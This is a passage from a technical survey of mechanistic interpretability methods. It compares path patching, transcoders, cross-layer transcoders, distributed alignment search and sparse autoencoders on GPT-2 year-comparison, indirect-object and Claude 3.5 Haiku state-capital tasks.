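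Hanna and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They gave the original prompt only to the paths in the circuit and the altered one to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two prompts, the difference was −36.6%. A negative value makes sense if the circuit now favours years soon after 01, since most of these are too early for the real start year.

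The 89% is a ratio of two averages, so errors in opposite directions on different sentences can cancel out. The circuit also produced a sharper cutoff than the full model, 8% against 6%, so the parts left out soften the cutoff as well as adding a little accuracy.

The same tools also provided evidence against the explanation that the model compares start years by their positions on a curve. Hanna and colleagues' plot of the vectors that enter the MLPs had suggested this, because the start years lay in order along a curve. Removing the dimensions of this plot hardly changed performance. Removing all the information about YY that a linear method could extract from the heads' output still left a probability difference of 64.7%. How the MLPs turn the start year into the right set of endings remained unknown.

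The circuit also works in other sentences. On "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", it restored 98.8% of performance. But GPT-2 also uses the same components after "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where it wrongly predicts a later year.

### The transcoder account

Dunefsky and colleagues revisited the task using transcoders for every layer of GPT-2 small. Starting from a single prompt, they traced the strongest contributions backward to features in the MLP 10 transcoder, then through head 9.1 to features in earlier layers. This path agrees with the circuit found by path patching.

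They then examined the weights of this connection. Suppose feature $i$ in layer 0 is active at the start year and feature $j$ is in layer 10 at the end of the sentence. The contribution of $i$ to $j$ through the head is

$$s \cdot f_i(x) \cdot \bigl((W d_i) \cdot e_j\bigr)$$

where $s$ is how strongly the head attends to the start year, $W$ is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it carries over, and $d_i$ and $e_j$ are the decoder and encoder vectors as before. The last factor is again the same for every prompt. To see what a layer 0 feature responds to, again without running any text, Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of its encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary.

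They applied this to the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most across 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year. The layer 0 features with the strongest fixed connections to them had two-digit numbers among their top tokens. GPT-2 has only 100 such tokens in a vocabulary of more than 50,000, so this is unlikely to be chance. Each of the three most variable features responds to start years in a certain range and promotes the years that follow. These features are easier to interpret than the neurons, some of which promote late years whatever the start year is.

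Features also gave a shorter description than neurons did. Dunefsky and colleagues kept the $k$ most variable features or neurons of MLP 10, set the rest to zero and measured the probability difference. With fewer than 24 units kept, features did better than neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the full model's performance. But the transcoder never matched the full model's performance, and its own dropped sharply at the 24th feature.

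Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this feature did harm because it promotes all years about equally, but that can't be the whole reason. Their version of the measure uses only the relative probabilities of the year tokens, which an equal boost leaves unchanged. The harm may come from the feature's effect on the next layer. The comparison may also underrate neurons, because it ranks them by how much they vary rather than by how much they affect the output. The choice of score made a large difference in the comparison by Arora and colleagues.

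Training the transcoders took more compute than the direct study. Each GPT-2 transcoder took about half an hour on an A100, so the 12 layers needed roughly six hours. Searching for good settings took about 200 more runs, or around 100 hours at the same speed. Hanna and colleagues could run all their final experiments in less than 24 hours on one A100.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) later reused the GPT-2 transcoders in *Circuit Insights* to see how many features they could describe from weights alone. They derived candidate tokens for each feature and kept those that activated it when they ran the model. This gave a description for 58.8% of the features. Most of the others depend on context, which the weights don't show.

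### The CLT account

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, covers the same task in the same model with slightly shorter prompts. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens, then computed an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

Producing the graph did not require specifying a component or an altered prompt. Many of its features were at the token "11" and had connections to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Goodfire took the 16 features with the strongest effect on each of the ten most likely endings. To interpret them, it ran about 100 prompts with different start years and plotted which endings each feature promoted.

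Some of the most influential features respond to large numbers. One is active before the later years in a passage full of dates, and even before a date in Roman numerals. Another is also active before prices and percentages. But the endings these features promote hardly depend on the start year. The feature with the most influence on the ending 18 mainly promotes endings above 60, regardless of the start year.

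Other features are much narrower than anything in the earlier accounts. One affects the prediction only for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes endings between about 10 and 30. Another affects the prediction only for start year 11. Goodfire compares these features to entries in a lookup table.

Some features had no clear counterpart in the direct study. One promotes even endings after odd start years, and in ordinary text it is active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of five. A third promotes low endings after low start years, which Goodfire describes as the inverse of the task. But this feature could still help with the task by keeping the event to a plausible length, as Hanna and colleagues say MLP 11 does. For a start year of 11, for example, the endings from 12 to 26 are both low and valid.

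Goodfire chose its features using a single prompt, and notes that combining several prompts might have removed some of the distracting features. It also found some features whose plots didn't match the passages that activate them most strongly, and could not explain why.

### What the agreement is worth

| | Hanna and colleagues | Dunefsky and colleagues | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | The task and which fact to vary | The circuit and the role of MLP 10 | The circuit and the behaviour of its neurons |
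| Trained | Nothing | A transcoder for each layer | A CLT for the whole model |
| Tested on the original model | Single connections, the whole circuit and its reverse | Neurons of MLP 10; features only with the transcoder in place of MLP 10 | No interventions reported |
| Missed | How the MLPs turn the start year into valid endings | Why head 9.1 attends to the start year | The role of individual heads; features specific to other start years |

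All three accounts trace the prediction from the digits of the start year to late MLP computations at the end of the sentence. Part of this agreement was inevitable, because MLP 10 promotes year endings above the start year's, and the features of any dictionary that accurately reproduces the layer's output must add up to the same pattern.

Head 9.1 is better evidence. Dunefsky and colleagues knew it was in the circuit, but the calculation they used to rank contributions didn't rely on this knowledge and could have pointed to any of more than a hundred other heads. The fixed weights, which don't depend on a choice of prompts, then supported the same connection. Path patching and transcoders can mislead for different reasons, so errors are unlikely to have led both methods to the same head.

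The agreement is weaker evidence that a dictionary would have led researchers to the mechanism if nobody had already known it. Goodfire knew which pattern to look for and selected the features it describes by hand. Someone with only the 1711 graph would have seen features for large numbers, even numbers and multiples of five, and might have concluded that GPT-2 recalls typical dates. The comparison becomes visible only when the start year varies, and Hanna and colleagues designed their prompts to vary it from the beginning.

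Dunefsky and colleagues ran a separate test to address the problem of hindsight. They picked nine features from one GPT-2 transcoder and tried to work out from the circuits what each responds to, without seeing the text that activates it. They count five successes, two near successes and two failures. One success was a feature for semicolons in academic citations. One near success was a feature that responds strongly to "He was caught" and hardly at all to "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLPs, its activation on the second sentence rose from 0.8 to 9.0, so the transcoders had lost much of the distinction. The successes show that transcoders can reveal a function the researcher doesn't already know, though the test covered single features and not a whole behaviour.

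The three accounts also differ in the units they describe. Hanna and colleagues describe many neurons with broad, overlapping effects, Dunefsky and colleagues describe a few features for ranges of years, and Goodfire describes a mixture that includes special cases for a single year. The special cases might be real, since Hanna and colleagues could not rule out that the MLPs had memorised the valid endings for each start year. They might also come from the training of the CLT, because the sparsity penalty favours using one narrow feature in place of several broad ones.

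Intervening on the original model could help determine whether the feature for the start year 11 is real. If it is, subtracting its contribution should lower the probability of end years just above 11 when the war begins in 1711 and change nothing when it begins in 1741.

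## Identifying the indirect object: testing a hypothesis already stated

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of this sentence, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* explains the behaviour as a short algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Later researchers took this algorithm as given and used it to compare how well different methods test a specific claim.

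Three main groups of attention heads carry out the algorithm:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the last token. They attend to the second "John" and pass on information that makes later heads attend less to that name.
- Name-mover heads also act at the last token. They attend to the earlier names and copy whatever they attend to, which by now is mostly "Mary".

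The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. It includes two heads that lower the score of the correct name, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. The researchers examined the MLPs only briefly. The model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but failed when they removed all the later ones at once.

The logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averages 3.56 over prompts from 15 templates. To measure the circuit's faithfulness, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on similar sentences that contain three different names. The difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retains 87% of the logit difference.

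A circuit can score well on this measure and still be missing parts. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over the copying. They therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking that the effect on both was the same. Removing random selections or whole groups of heads gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search for the worst selection found discrepancies of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the two opposing heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. But even removing random selections of heads showed that this smaller circuit was incomplete.

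If the model relies on repetition to rule out John, as the algorithm implies, then repeating Mary as well should cause errors. When the researchers inserted an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands something over, GPT-2 gave the subject a higher probability than the indirect object in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

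### From algorithm to variables

The S-inhibition heads pass on two facts: which name is repeated and where that name first appeared. In the example, the repeated name is "John", and it first appeared as the second name in the sentence. Either fact is enough to steer the name movers away from John, and on ordinary prompts both point to the same name. To separate their effects, the researchers patched in activations from prompts where only one fact had changed, and found that position matters more.

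Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned this finding into a causal model, a small set of variables with a rule for computing each one. Their model computes the repeated name and its position from the prompt and predicts the logit difference as a linear function:

$$\text{logit difference} = c + \alpha\,p + \beta\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position information fits the prompt and −1 if it doesn't, and $t$ is defined the same way for the name information. The constants come from fitting the formula to GPT-2's behaviour.

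An interchange intervention tests such a causal model. The researcher runs a base prompt but gives one variable the value it has on a source prompt. They calculate the result in the causal model, and measure the result in the network by patching the part that supposedly carries the variable.

The base is the usual sentence, and the source is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the repeated name in both, but in the source he comes first. Swapping the position variable changes $p$ from 1 to −1 and leaves $t$ unchanged, so the logit difference should fall by $2\alpha$. If the source also reverses the roles of the two names, the same swap should still lower the logit difference by $2\alpha$. A fall of $2\alpha + 2\beta$ would mean that the patched part also encodes the name.

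When the causal model predicts a specific output, the score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model produce the same output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers first propose the algorithm, then look for its variables in the network.

### Distributed alignment search

To swap a variable, researchers need to know which part of an activation carries it. Patching a whole S-inhibition head may move both the name and the position. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, looks for a smaller subspace:

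1. The researcher states the causal model and chooses a variable, a place in the network and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. A rotation, random at the start, expresses the activation in new coordinates. The first $k$ of them stand for the variable.
3. For each pair of prompts, the procedure copies these $k$ coordinates from the source into the base, keeps the base's other coordinates, rotates the vector back and lets the network finish its computation.
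4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the network's output moves closer to the causal model's prediction. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. The researcher measures the accuracy of the swaps on pairs that played no part in the training.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and carries the variable as their sum. The base activation is (3, 1), with sum 4, and the source activation is (0, 2), with sum 2. Copying only the first coordinate from source to base gives (0, 1), with sum 1, and copying only the second gives (3, 2), with sum 5. Copying both gives the correct sum of 2, but it also overwrites the difference between the coordinates, which may carry other information.

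DAS can use the sum and the difference as its coordinates, apart from a scaling factor. The base has sum 4 and difference 2. After the swap it should have the source's sum, 2, and its own difference, also 2. The only vector with both is (2, 0). In general, for a unit direction $u$,

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + u\,\bigl(u \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\bigr)$$

With $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, this adds (−1, −1) to (3, 1) and gives the same result.

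A correct hypothesis can fail a causal test if the researcher intervenes in the wrong coordinates. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. It codes true as 1 and false as 0, and its two neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees. The output is the sum of the neurons minus 1.8, and a positive value means "true". With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, replacing the base's first input with the source's should make the output positive. Swapping the first neuron's value instead gives −0.26, which seems to refute the hypothesis. Undoing the rotation before the swap gives 0.08, as predicted.

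High accuracy is limited evidence too. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by a single word. DAS reached 100% accuracy with a subspace that seemed to carry the relation between the two words, for instance that "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words, which are enough to work out the relation, but that the network had not yet computed the relation at that point.

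DAS also needs the right number of dimensions, which researchers originally had to find by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a mask learned along with the rotation.

### Supervised dictionaries as a standard for SAEs

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) made a direct comparison with SAEs in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They reasoned that if the relevant variables are known, one should be able to build a good dictionary for the task by hand and see how close an SAE comes to it.

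Their variables are the indirect object (IO), the subject (S) and the order of the two names (Pos). They approximate the activation $a$ of a component as its average plus one vector for each variable:

$$a \approx \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

The vector for a particular value is a difference of averages. For Mary as the indirect object,

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

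This requires labelled prompts and some averaging, but no gradient descent. Makelov and colleagues then ran three tests on groups of heads in the circuit.

To test sufficiency, they replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the usual logit difference (about 3.3 on their prompts) remained.

For necessity, they did the reverse and kept only what the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, added to the average activation. If the dictionary captures everything relevant, this should do as much damage as replacing the activations with their average alone. With $D_0$ for the normal logit difference, $D_{\text{mean}}$ for its value when only the average is left and $D_{\text{err}}$ for its value when the reconstruction error is left as well, the score is

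$$1 - \frac{|D_{\text{err}} - D_{\text{mean}}|}{|D_0 - D_{\text{mean}}|}$$

If these values were 3.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the score would be 90%.

To test control, they edited one variable and left the others unchanged. For example, to change Mary to Alex, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the one for Alex. They counted the edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same token as it did when they patched in the activation from a real prompt about Alex.

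The hand-built dictionaries did well on all three tests. Standard SAEs trained only on prompts for this task did well on sufficiency and necessity, but those trained on general web text did not.

An SAE has no ready-made feature for "the indirect object is Mary", so for the control test Makelov and colleagues used a greedy search to choose up to two features to remove or add that would bring the activation as close as possible to the target. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, since an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order could pass by overwriting the whole activation. Standard SAEs did markedly worse than the hand-built dictionaries. Two newer designs, gated SAEs and SAEs that keep only the largest feature activations, came close to the hand-built dictionaries when trained on the task. The researchers had set the second design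 to three active features per activation, the same number as in the hand-built dictionary.

On the year-comparison task from the previous case, swapping two features of a task-trained SAE gave the same result as patching in the real activation 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no intervention.

These results support SAEs as a technique, but they give weaker support for training one large dictionary and using it for every question. The successful SAEs were trained on only one kind of sentence, so they lack most of the reusability that justifies the effort of training a dictionary. Makelov and colleagues also took their three variables from the circuit that path patching had found, and report that the choice of variables was crucial.

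Two of their observations show how an SAE can lack the feature a hypothesis requires. In one name mover head, the vectors that determine where the head attends carry both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. At best, the SAEs had a recognisable feature for 85% of the indirect-object names but only 10% of the subject names. The vectors for the subject are slightly shorter, and when the researchers shrank the indirect-object vectors, more subject features appeared. The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs split it into ten or more features, each active on a small subset of prompts with no clear meaning.

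### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The causal model above comes from *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark covers several tasks and four language models, and it has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for locating variables.

In the circuit track, researchers keep more and more of the model's connections and record how much of the behaviour survives at each size. The score measures how far this curve is from 100%, so 0 is perfect. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, random circuits score 0.75, patching each connection separately scores 0.02, and attribution patching scores 0.03. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, however, patching each connection separately scores 0.49 and attribution patching scores 0.15. A version of attribution patching that takes gradients at several points between the two prompts scores 0.02. Mueller and colleagues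 suggest that patching each connection separately did badly partly because it is slow, so they used fewer examples.

The variable track compares DAS with methods that select from ready-made units. One selects from the plain coordinates of an activation vector, which the benchmark calls neurons, and another from the features of publicly available SAEs. Both learn which units to swap by training with the causal model's predictions. The SAE method therefore also uses the hypothesis, but only to choose among existing directions. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

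| Variable | DAS | Plain coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position of the right answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Multiple choice: letter of the right answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carried one in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

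DAS has the best average in every row, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that can build a new direction for the variable. SAE features do worse than plain coordinates throughout, which is more informative. If the SAEs had separated these variables into their own features, selecting from them should have been easier. The splitting that Makelov and colleagues observed is one possible explanation. DAS also needs little data, since the multiple-choice results come from only about 100 training examples.

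None of the methods does well at finding the variable for the carried 1, and on Gemma 2 2B all of them are near chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a way that no linear subspace can capture. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a failed search is only limited evidence against the hypothesis.

For indirect object identification, the benchmark has results for GPT-2's S-inhibition heads but none for SAEs. The score is the mean squared error between the logit difference the causal model predicts and the one the network produces, so lower is better.

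| Variable | DAS | Plain coordinates | Whole heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the repeated name | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.45 |
| Identity of the repeated name | 2.08 | 2.35 | 2.82 |

The best division by whole heads assigned position to three of the four heads and identity to the fourth. Choosing directions within the heads worked better, though for position DAS did almost no better than plain coordinates. The remaining errors are large. A squared error of 2.1 corresponds to about 1.4 logits, while the average logit difference in the original study was 3.56. The two variables can be separated, but the causal model predicts the size of the effect only roughly.

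Mueller and colleagues also discard every prompt that the model gets wrong, so the benchmark doesn't measure what happens inside the model on those prompts. GPT-2 answered 92% of their indirect-object prompts correctly, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its own set.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises later results. One team entered two versions of DAS with nonlinear functions. On Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to 84% for its continent. It rose less for the position of a multiple-choice answer, from 77% to 81%, and did not improve for the carried 1 in arithmetic. No team entered a method for the indirect-object variables.

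### When the search finds the wrong pathway

DAS selects a subspace because swapping it produces the predicted output. The main objection to the method is that a swap can do this even if the model doesn't normally use the variable in that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the swap can activate a dormant pathway, one that the model does not normally use for the behaviour.

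Three coordinates are enough to show the effect. Suppose an input $x$, either −1 or 1, produces the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is the first coordinate plus twice the second. The first coordinate does all the work. The second would affect the output but is always 0, and the third varies with the input but has no effect. Let the base be (−1, 0, −1), with output −1, and the source (1, 0, 1), with output 1. Applying the formula for a DAS swap to three different directions gives:

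| Direction (before scaling to length 1) | Activation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 0) | 1 |

All three swaps produce the source's output, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. But swapping along the direction (0, 1, 1) leaves the first coordinate at its old value. Because the third coordinate changes, the swap also moves the second coordinate away from 0, its value on every real input.

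Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers who patch subspaces need further evidence, not that they should stop. In the example, swapping the parts of a direction separately can provide some of that evidence. For (0, 1, 1), neither part has any effect alone, because the second coordinate is 0 in both runs and the output ignores the third. For (1, 0, 1), the first coordinate alone produces the whole effect.

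The example also suggests a defence of DAS. The direction (1, 0, 1) includes a coordinate that the output ignores, yet swapping it reproduces the source's activation exactly. So a critic who calls a DAS result an illusion has to show that the part of the direction that affects the output is normally dormant, not just that another part has no effect.

This is harder to check in a language model, where later layers are nonlinear and few directions have exactly zero effect. Knowing the circuit helps by limiting where to search. For the indirect-object variables, Mueller and colleagues searched only in the four heads that path patching had already connected to the name movers. The risk grows as the search becomes more flexible. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear versions of DAS may find variables that the model doesn't contain, and they call for more controls before anyone relies on the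 higher scores.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, extend the objection to other methods, including dictionaries. They argue that every causal claim depends on identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which an experiment's result supports that claim rather than another explanation. They say researchers should list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false.

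Lin and Liu list three conditions for activation patching: the circuit must include every pathway that matters, patching must not activate dormant pathways, and the chosen measure must capture the behaviour. Distributed alignment search (DAS) requires that the match between variables and subspaces holds under intervention, and that the search has found a real match rather than an artefact of the optimisation.

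SAEs require more assumptions. The dictionary must recover the directions that the model itself uses, each feature must stand for one concept and have no simpler parts, and no relevant feature may be missing. Lin and Liu point to experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE had no equivalent in a smaller one. Intervening on a feature can show that it affects the output, but not that it is one of the model's own units. These assumptions remain a problem for SAEs even though DAS may find a false subspace.

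Lin and Liu's evidence on how often researchers neglect these assumptions is weaker. One person assessed ten papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. Two people then assessed 30 papers and again found none, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, which don't show what the main text contains.

They also judge *Interpretability in the Wild* too harshly. Its circuit has 26 heads, not the 10 they give it. The paper's greedy search for missing components could have proved its claims false, and the paper reports that the circuit failed this test, but they leave it out.

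## A two-step question about a state capital: whether the traced steps are real

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model's output would be the same whether it takes these two steps internally or has memorised that sentences about Dallas and a capital continue with "Austin".

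In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a CLT with 30 million features to compute an attribution graph for this prompt. They manually grouped features with related meanings. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin" features. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

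With the graph, researchers didn't have to name "state" as a variable in advance, as they would have with DAS. But the graph describes the replacement model, so the Texas step still has to be tested on Haiku itself. The example was also chosen from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Building the graph

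To build the graph, researchers run the prompt through the original model and record the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position), the normalisation denominators, and the errors. The model divides the residual stream by a normalisation denominator, which depends on the stream's overall size, before a layer reads it. The error at each layer and position is the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction.

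They then hold all three fixed and replace the MLPs with CLT features. On this prompt, the resulting model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. The recorded errors make up for whatever the CLT gets wrong, so this agreement is not evidence that the features are right.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold. Everything between features is addition and multiplication by constants, so each feature's input splits exactly into contributions. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the embeddings (initial vectors) of the prompt's tokens, the errors and the output logits. As with the per-layer transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues, the connection from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

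$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all paths from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The target's input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming connections.

Suppose a "say Austin" feature has three of them, with invented numbers: 1.2 from a Texas feature, 0.5 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.3 from an error node. The 1.2 might come from a source activation of 3.0 and a virtual weight of 0.4. The total is

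$$1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.0$$

If the feature's threshold is 1.6, it is active at strength 2.0. Texas supplies 60% of the input. Another 15% comes from error nodes and is unexplained, because error nodes have no incoming connections to trace.

The sum describes what happened on this run, but it may not predict what would happen after a change. Without the contribution of 0.5, the input would be 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature would switch off completely instead of losing a quarter of its strength.

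### Pruning

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $N$, the three inputs of the "say Austin" feature become 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them, and the strength of a path is the product of its connections:

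$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Here $N^2$ covers paths of two connections, $N^3$ paths of three, and so on. To continue the example, suppose the Texas feature gets 70% of its input from the token "Dallas" and 30% from an error node, while the "say a capital" feature gets 80% from the token "capital" and 20% from an error node. If the output depends only on the "say Austin" feature, the influence of the two tokens is

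$$0.60 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.42 + 0.20 = 0.62$$

The replacement score is the share that comes from the prompt's tokens, here 0.62. The other 0.38 comes from errors. The score is strict because an error anywhere along a path reduces it.

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of connections roughly 500-fold. For one prompt about an acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% left 236. The procedure uses absolute values, so a node that strongly suppresses the answer also counts as influential.

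Pruning rarely removes the intermediate step in two-step questions about capitals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested an automated labelling system on 100 such questions, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The system found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 graphs and missed the features in two others. Only one pruned graph had none. Arora and colleagues also found the two steps in graphs built from neurons. The Texas step is therefore not specific to one prompt or one dictionary, though its appearance in a graph doesn't establish that the model relies on it.

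### Suppressing and swapping Texas

Lindsey and colleagues tested the account on Haiku itself, fixing the labels and groups before measuring any effects. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations. Suppressing Dallas weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas mostly unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with words that were not capitals.

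For the swap, the researchers computed a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a corresponding group of California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some required stronger activation of the new features.

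Some of these results were bound to come out as predicted. For each intervention, the researchers choose a range of layers, calculate the changed MLP outputs for that range once and hold them fixed. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, the effect of a layer 1 feature on a layer 3 feature follows directly from the weights that produced the graph. Only effects beyond the range, especially the effect on the model's answer, can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the answers as the most important evidence.

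Predicting "Sacramento" was a demanding test. Random damage to the model might have stopped it from saying "Austin", but it would hardly have produced the capital of the one state whose features the researchers had activated. The result shows that Haiku's later layers can get from California to Sacramento, but it is less informative about how much the original answer depended on the Texas features. The researchers often push features well beyond their normal range, because setting them to zero tends to have too little effect, and a strong enough push could override a shortcut that bypasses Texas and normally contributes most to the answer.

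### How well graphs predict interventions

The Dallas experiments test one graph. To find out how reliable graphs are in general, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence that the graph assigns to each pair of features was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical. Influence over all paths also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct connection to the output did, and much better than the feature's activation alone did.

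This correlation benefits from the guaranteed effects just described, since each intervention covered three layers starting with the feature's own. A harder test is to make the same change in the original model and in the version with CLT features, then compare what happens in the layers above. For their 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the change and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These two numbers fit together. If the two resulting changes have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the squared distance between them, relative to their squared length, is

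$$2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

An angle with a cosine of 0.8 is about 37 degrees, so one layer later the replacement predicts roughly the right direction.

The errors accumulate over further layers. The predicted direction gets gradually worse, and the predicted size can be far off, especially for larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, a larger residual stream produces a larger normalisation denominator, which dampens the change.

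A graph therefore predicts a feature's effect a few layers later more accurately than its effect at the other end of the model. The successful case studies are compatible with this because their tests are less demanding. They change whole groups of features, use the range of layers with the largest effect, and check whether the result goes in the right direction. The predictions may be less accurate for Haiku than for the 18-layer model, since the reconstruction error is 21.7% for Haiku's largest CLT and 11.5% for the 18-layer model's.

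### What shorter paths leave out

Ameisen and colleagues compare graphs from a CLT and from per-layer transcoders on two prompts for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each kind of dictionary:

| Prompt | Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analogy about capitals | Average path length from tokens to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| "Examiner interviews are available via" (telephone) | Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
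| The same | Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors, so a partly explained node gets partial credit. On this prompt, the two kinds of dictionary explain individual nodes about equally well, but the CLT is better at tracing the answer back to the prompt because its paths are shorter and have fewer places where an error can enter.

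Many of the steps that a CLT removes just repeat earlier ones. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so later layers have to keep amplifying a piece of information or it would become too weak relative to the rest. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The CLT merges these into features in layer 1.

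The graph built from per-layer transcoders shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The graph built from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) doesn't show this. If the model works this way, the CLT reaches the same output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lack of mechanistic faithfulness, and it doesn't show up in the reconstruction error.

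Per-layer transcoders aren't clearly more faithful than a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the perturbation test. They predict the change one layer later with less error, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then accumulate slightly faster, and they predict directions about as accurately as a CLT does.

### A transcoder that memorises

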